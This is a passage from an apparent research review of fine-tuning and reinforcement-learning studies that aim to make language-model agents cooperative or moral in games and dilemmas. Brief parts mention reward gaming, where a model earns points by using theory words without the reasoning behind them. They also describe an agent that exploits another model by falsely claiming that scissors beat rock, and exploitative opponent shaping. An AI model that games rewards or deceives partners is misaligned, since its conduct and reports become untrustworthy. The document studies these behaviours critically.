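Instead of rewarding a model's choices, researchers can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked example answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best strategies under two utility functions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the corresponding reasoning and choices. Before this training, GPT-4o nearly always cooperated in their games unless its partner had already defected, and it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs.

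One version of the model learned from a self-interested utility function. The other learned from a function that combines self-interest with a concern from Kant's ethics, namely what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Without the terms for inequality in the researchers' general formula, it is

$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x),$$

where x is the agent's strategy, y is the strategy it expects from its partner, and π is the agent's own payoff. The number κ is the weight on the payoff it would get if its partner used strategy x too.

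In a single donation game where both players choose at once, helping costs the agent 1 but would bring it 2 if its partner also helped. Helping is therefore worth −(1 − κ) + 2κ = −1 + 3κ, the same as if the agent put a weight of λ = κ on its partner's payoff. The agent helps once κ exceeds 1/3, even when it expects its partner to refuse.

The resemblance disappears if one player moves first. Suppose the agent's strategy is to help when moving first and to return help when moving second. If everyone followed this strategy, nobody would refuse first, so the κ term gives the agent no reason to help a partner who has refused. Refusing too gives the agent a higher payoff, so it refuses for any κ below 1. The Kantian formula therefore produces unconditional cooperation when players move simultaneously and conditional cooperation when the agent can see its partner's move. An evaluator who saw a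 model help in the simultaneous game couldn't assume that it would help a partner who had already refused.

Lu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned agents acted more consistently with their utility functions than the original model did in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. They then tested the agents in two settings outside these games.

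The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas about how a driverless car should act when it can't save everyone. Both versions endorsed saving more lives. The self-interested version was less willing to buy such a car if its family would be at risk, while the moral version's answers stayed the same. This difference fits the preferences each version was meant to have, but these are stated choices about hypothetical people, so they don't show what either version would give up to help a partner in a game.

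The other setting was a market in which two firms repeatedly set prices. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level, the self-interested version set lower prices, and the moral version set the lowest. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the ordinary competitive price and the moral version charged much less.

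This carry-over is real but hard to attribute to the utility function. If we count only the two firms, asking what would happen if the rival set the same price favours a high price, because both firms would then earn monopoly profits. The moral version instead moved toward lower prices. It may have given weight to the customers' interests, or learned a broader idea of moral conduct from the worked reasoning. A designer might welcome either, but neither follows from concern for the partner in the game. This is another reason not to infer a trained model's goal from its utility function.

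### Unseen moral dilemmas

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained models on written dilemmas instead of games. Each dilemma had two options, such as killing or sparing a wounded enemy who would soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the options according to utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B to follow each theory.

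Choosing the option that matched the theory earned 3 points, choosing the other lost 1, and an unclear decision lost 3. The model could also earn up to 2 points by using words associated with the theory. Because of this cap, choosing the other option could earn at most 1 point, less than a matching choice with none of those words. But the model could still increase its reward by using the words without the reasoning they suggested.

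The test used 50 dilemmas that weren't among the 119 used for reinforcement learning. The alignment score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the one for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics lowered its score from the untrained model's 0.586.

The scores compare the three theories with each other and always add up to 1, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96% of the time. An and Du also picked the best point in training using the same 50 dilemmas, which somewhat inflates the final scores. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

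The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones and had the same format, although the paper calls this out-of-distribution generalisation. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can apply a learned pattern of moral choices to new examples of a familiar kind. It isn't evidence about reciprocity, because none of the test's variations removes a chance of repayment.

### Language models trained against one another

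In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than a pure defector but drifted towards defection. The same training led to greedy play in two games about dividing items. A model's initial tendency to cooperate may therefore not survive training on its own payoff.

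In the most complex of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide coins. Each round, both players get a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. The players see only their own hands, send each other a message, then say how many coins they want. When the player with the losing hand gives up a coin, that player loses 1 in value and the other can gain 10. Both do best over time if they report their hands honestly and let the winner of each round take all the coins.

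Piche and colleagues compared the greedy agents with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards and with agents trained by Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method. The table shows the average reward per round when these agents played each other.

| Pair (A with B) | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum-trained with sum-trained | 49.9 | 49.9 |
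| Sum-trained with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with sum-trained | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The sum-trained agents kept giving coins when their new partners were greedy agents, and they got little back. Generosity would explain this, but so would a habit of claiming few coins with a losing hand. The game has no rounds in which giving up coins benefits nobody, so these figures don't show which explanation is right.

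Advantage Alignment produced something closer to tit-for-tat. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than usual. The method replaces the agent's own advantage at step t with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^1$ is the agent's advantage, $A^2$ is its partner's, and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has recently done better than usual, training reinforces actions that benefit its partner. If it has done worse, training reinforces actions that harm its partner.

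Suppose helping in the donation game has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages is +2, the total for helping is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = +1, so training encourages helping. If the sum is −2, the total is −0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = −2, so training discourages it. The sum counts good results from any source, including luck, so it doesn't measure only what the partner has done.

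In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, which a purely selfish agent would have exploited. Against a partner that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. But in the two dividing games, Advantage Alignment agents did take some advantage of unconditional cooperators. Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish agents against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split, and the new agents learned to cooperate because the fixed agent repaid them. When the researchers similarly trained a selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without Advantage Alignment training, the agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

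So these agents still cooperate with some new partners, provided that those partners cooperate too. The evidence is narrower than the table might suggest, because "with itself" means that an agent played a copy from the same training run. Two agents trained separately might have learned different conventions. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and the same settings failed in all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B.

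*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested ShapeLLM, a different method in which one language model learns to influence another's learning. The paper covers both cooperative and exploitative uses. Because the same skill can serve either purpose, a model that learns to steer its partner towards cooperation hasn't necessarily learned to value the partner's payoff.

These experiments centre on repeated play, so they leave open what the agents would do in a single meeting. Training on a one-round game would favour selfish play, because the sum over earlier steps in the Advantage Alignment formula is empty and the added term vanishes. An agent trained on repeated games might still help in a single meeting, because it has learned to open with cooperation. Although that help would earn nothing, it would be a habit left over from games where helping first could bring later rewards.

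Evidence from models without this special training suggests that neither kind of carry-over is safe to assume. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorates drastically when the other players vary. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven model families before and after the general training that turns them into assistants, using the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the final aligned model. Showing the models more of the past lowered average cooperation at both trained stages, and in six of the seven families it did so by more than in the base model.

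The trained models also responded more strongly to the payoffs, cooperating less as the cost of cooperation rose or its benefit fell. The difference between the supervised and aligned models was not the same in single decisions as in repeated play. A training method that seems to make a model more cooperative in single decisions may therefore have a different effect in repeated play.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

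A decisive experiment would train agents to help equally readily for different reasons, then put them in unfamiliar games where nobody can repay them. The donation game makes it possible to match the incentives exactly, because a weight λ on the partner's payoff in a single meeting adds as much to the value of helping as an equal chance δ of repayment from tit-for-tat. With both set to 0.9, there would be four groups:

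| Reward | Training partner | Value of helping at c = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Tit-for-tat, δ = 0.9 | +1.7 |
| Own payoff plus 0.9 × partner's | Single meetings | +1.7 |
| Own payoff plus 0.9 × partner's | Tit-for-tat, δ = 0.9 | +3.6 |
| Own payoff | Single meetings | −1 |

The main comparison is between the two groups at +1.7. The designer should shuffle the labels and positions of the options, and vary c and b during training so that always helping isn't the best rule. Training must also credit an act of help with the reward it brings in later rounds. Otherwise the selfish agents won't learn to help tit-for-tat, and there will be no repaid helpers to test. This failure to learn seems to have happened in the work by Tennant and colleagues.

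Once both groups help equally often, the designer would stop training and give them the single-round test proposed earlier for language models. The test would use several unfamiliar games and include rounds where help benefits nobody. If the agents trained on repayment stopped helping and the others kept helping only where it was useful, each group would have learned roughly what its reward and training encouraged. If both groups kept helping where it was useful, the agents trained on repayment would have learned to be more generous than their reward required. If both stopped, rewarding agents for their partner's payoff wouldn't have been enough to make help carry over.

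The experiment would need many training runs. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs failed. At that failure rate, three runs would all succeed about 42% of the time, and the designer could easily think the method reliable.

Tennant and colleagues compared several rewards in one game and trained agents with partners that always cooperated, always defected or chose at random, none of which can repay help. But they report the transfer tests for agents trained with tit-for-tat or another learning model, so it is still unknown how removing repayment from training affects later behaviour.

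Piche and colleagues come closer in how they trained their agents. Their selfish agents learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent that repaid their help, while agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs helped because the partner's payoff counted in their reward. But the sum-trained agents also learned in repeated games with cooperative partners, so their help could have been repaid too. To separate cooperation from repaid reciprocity, an experiment would still need to train a sum-rewarded group in single meetings, then test both groups in the same unfamiliar games with no possibility of repayment.
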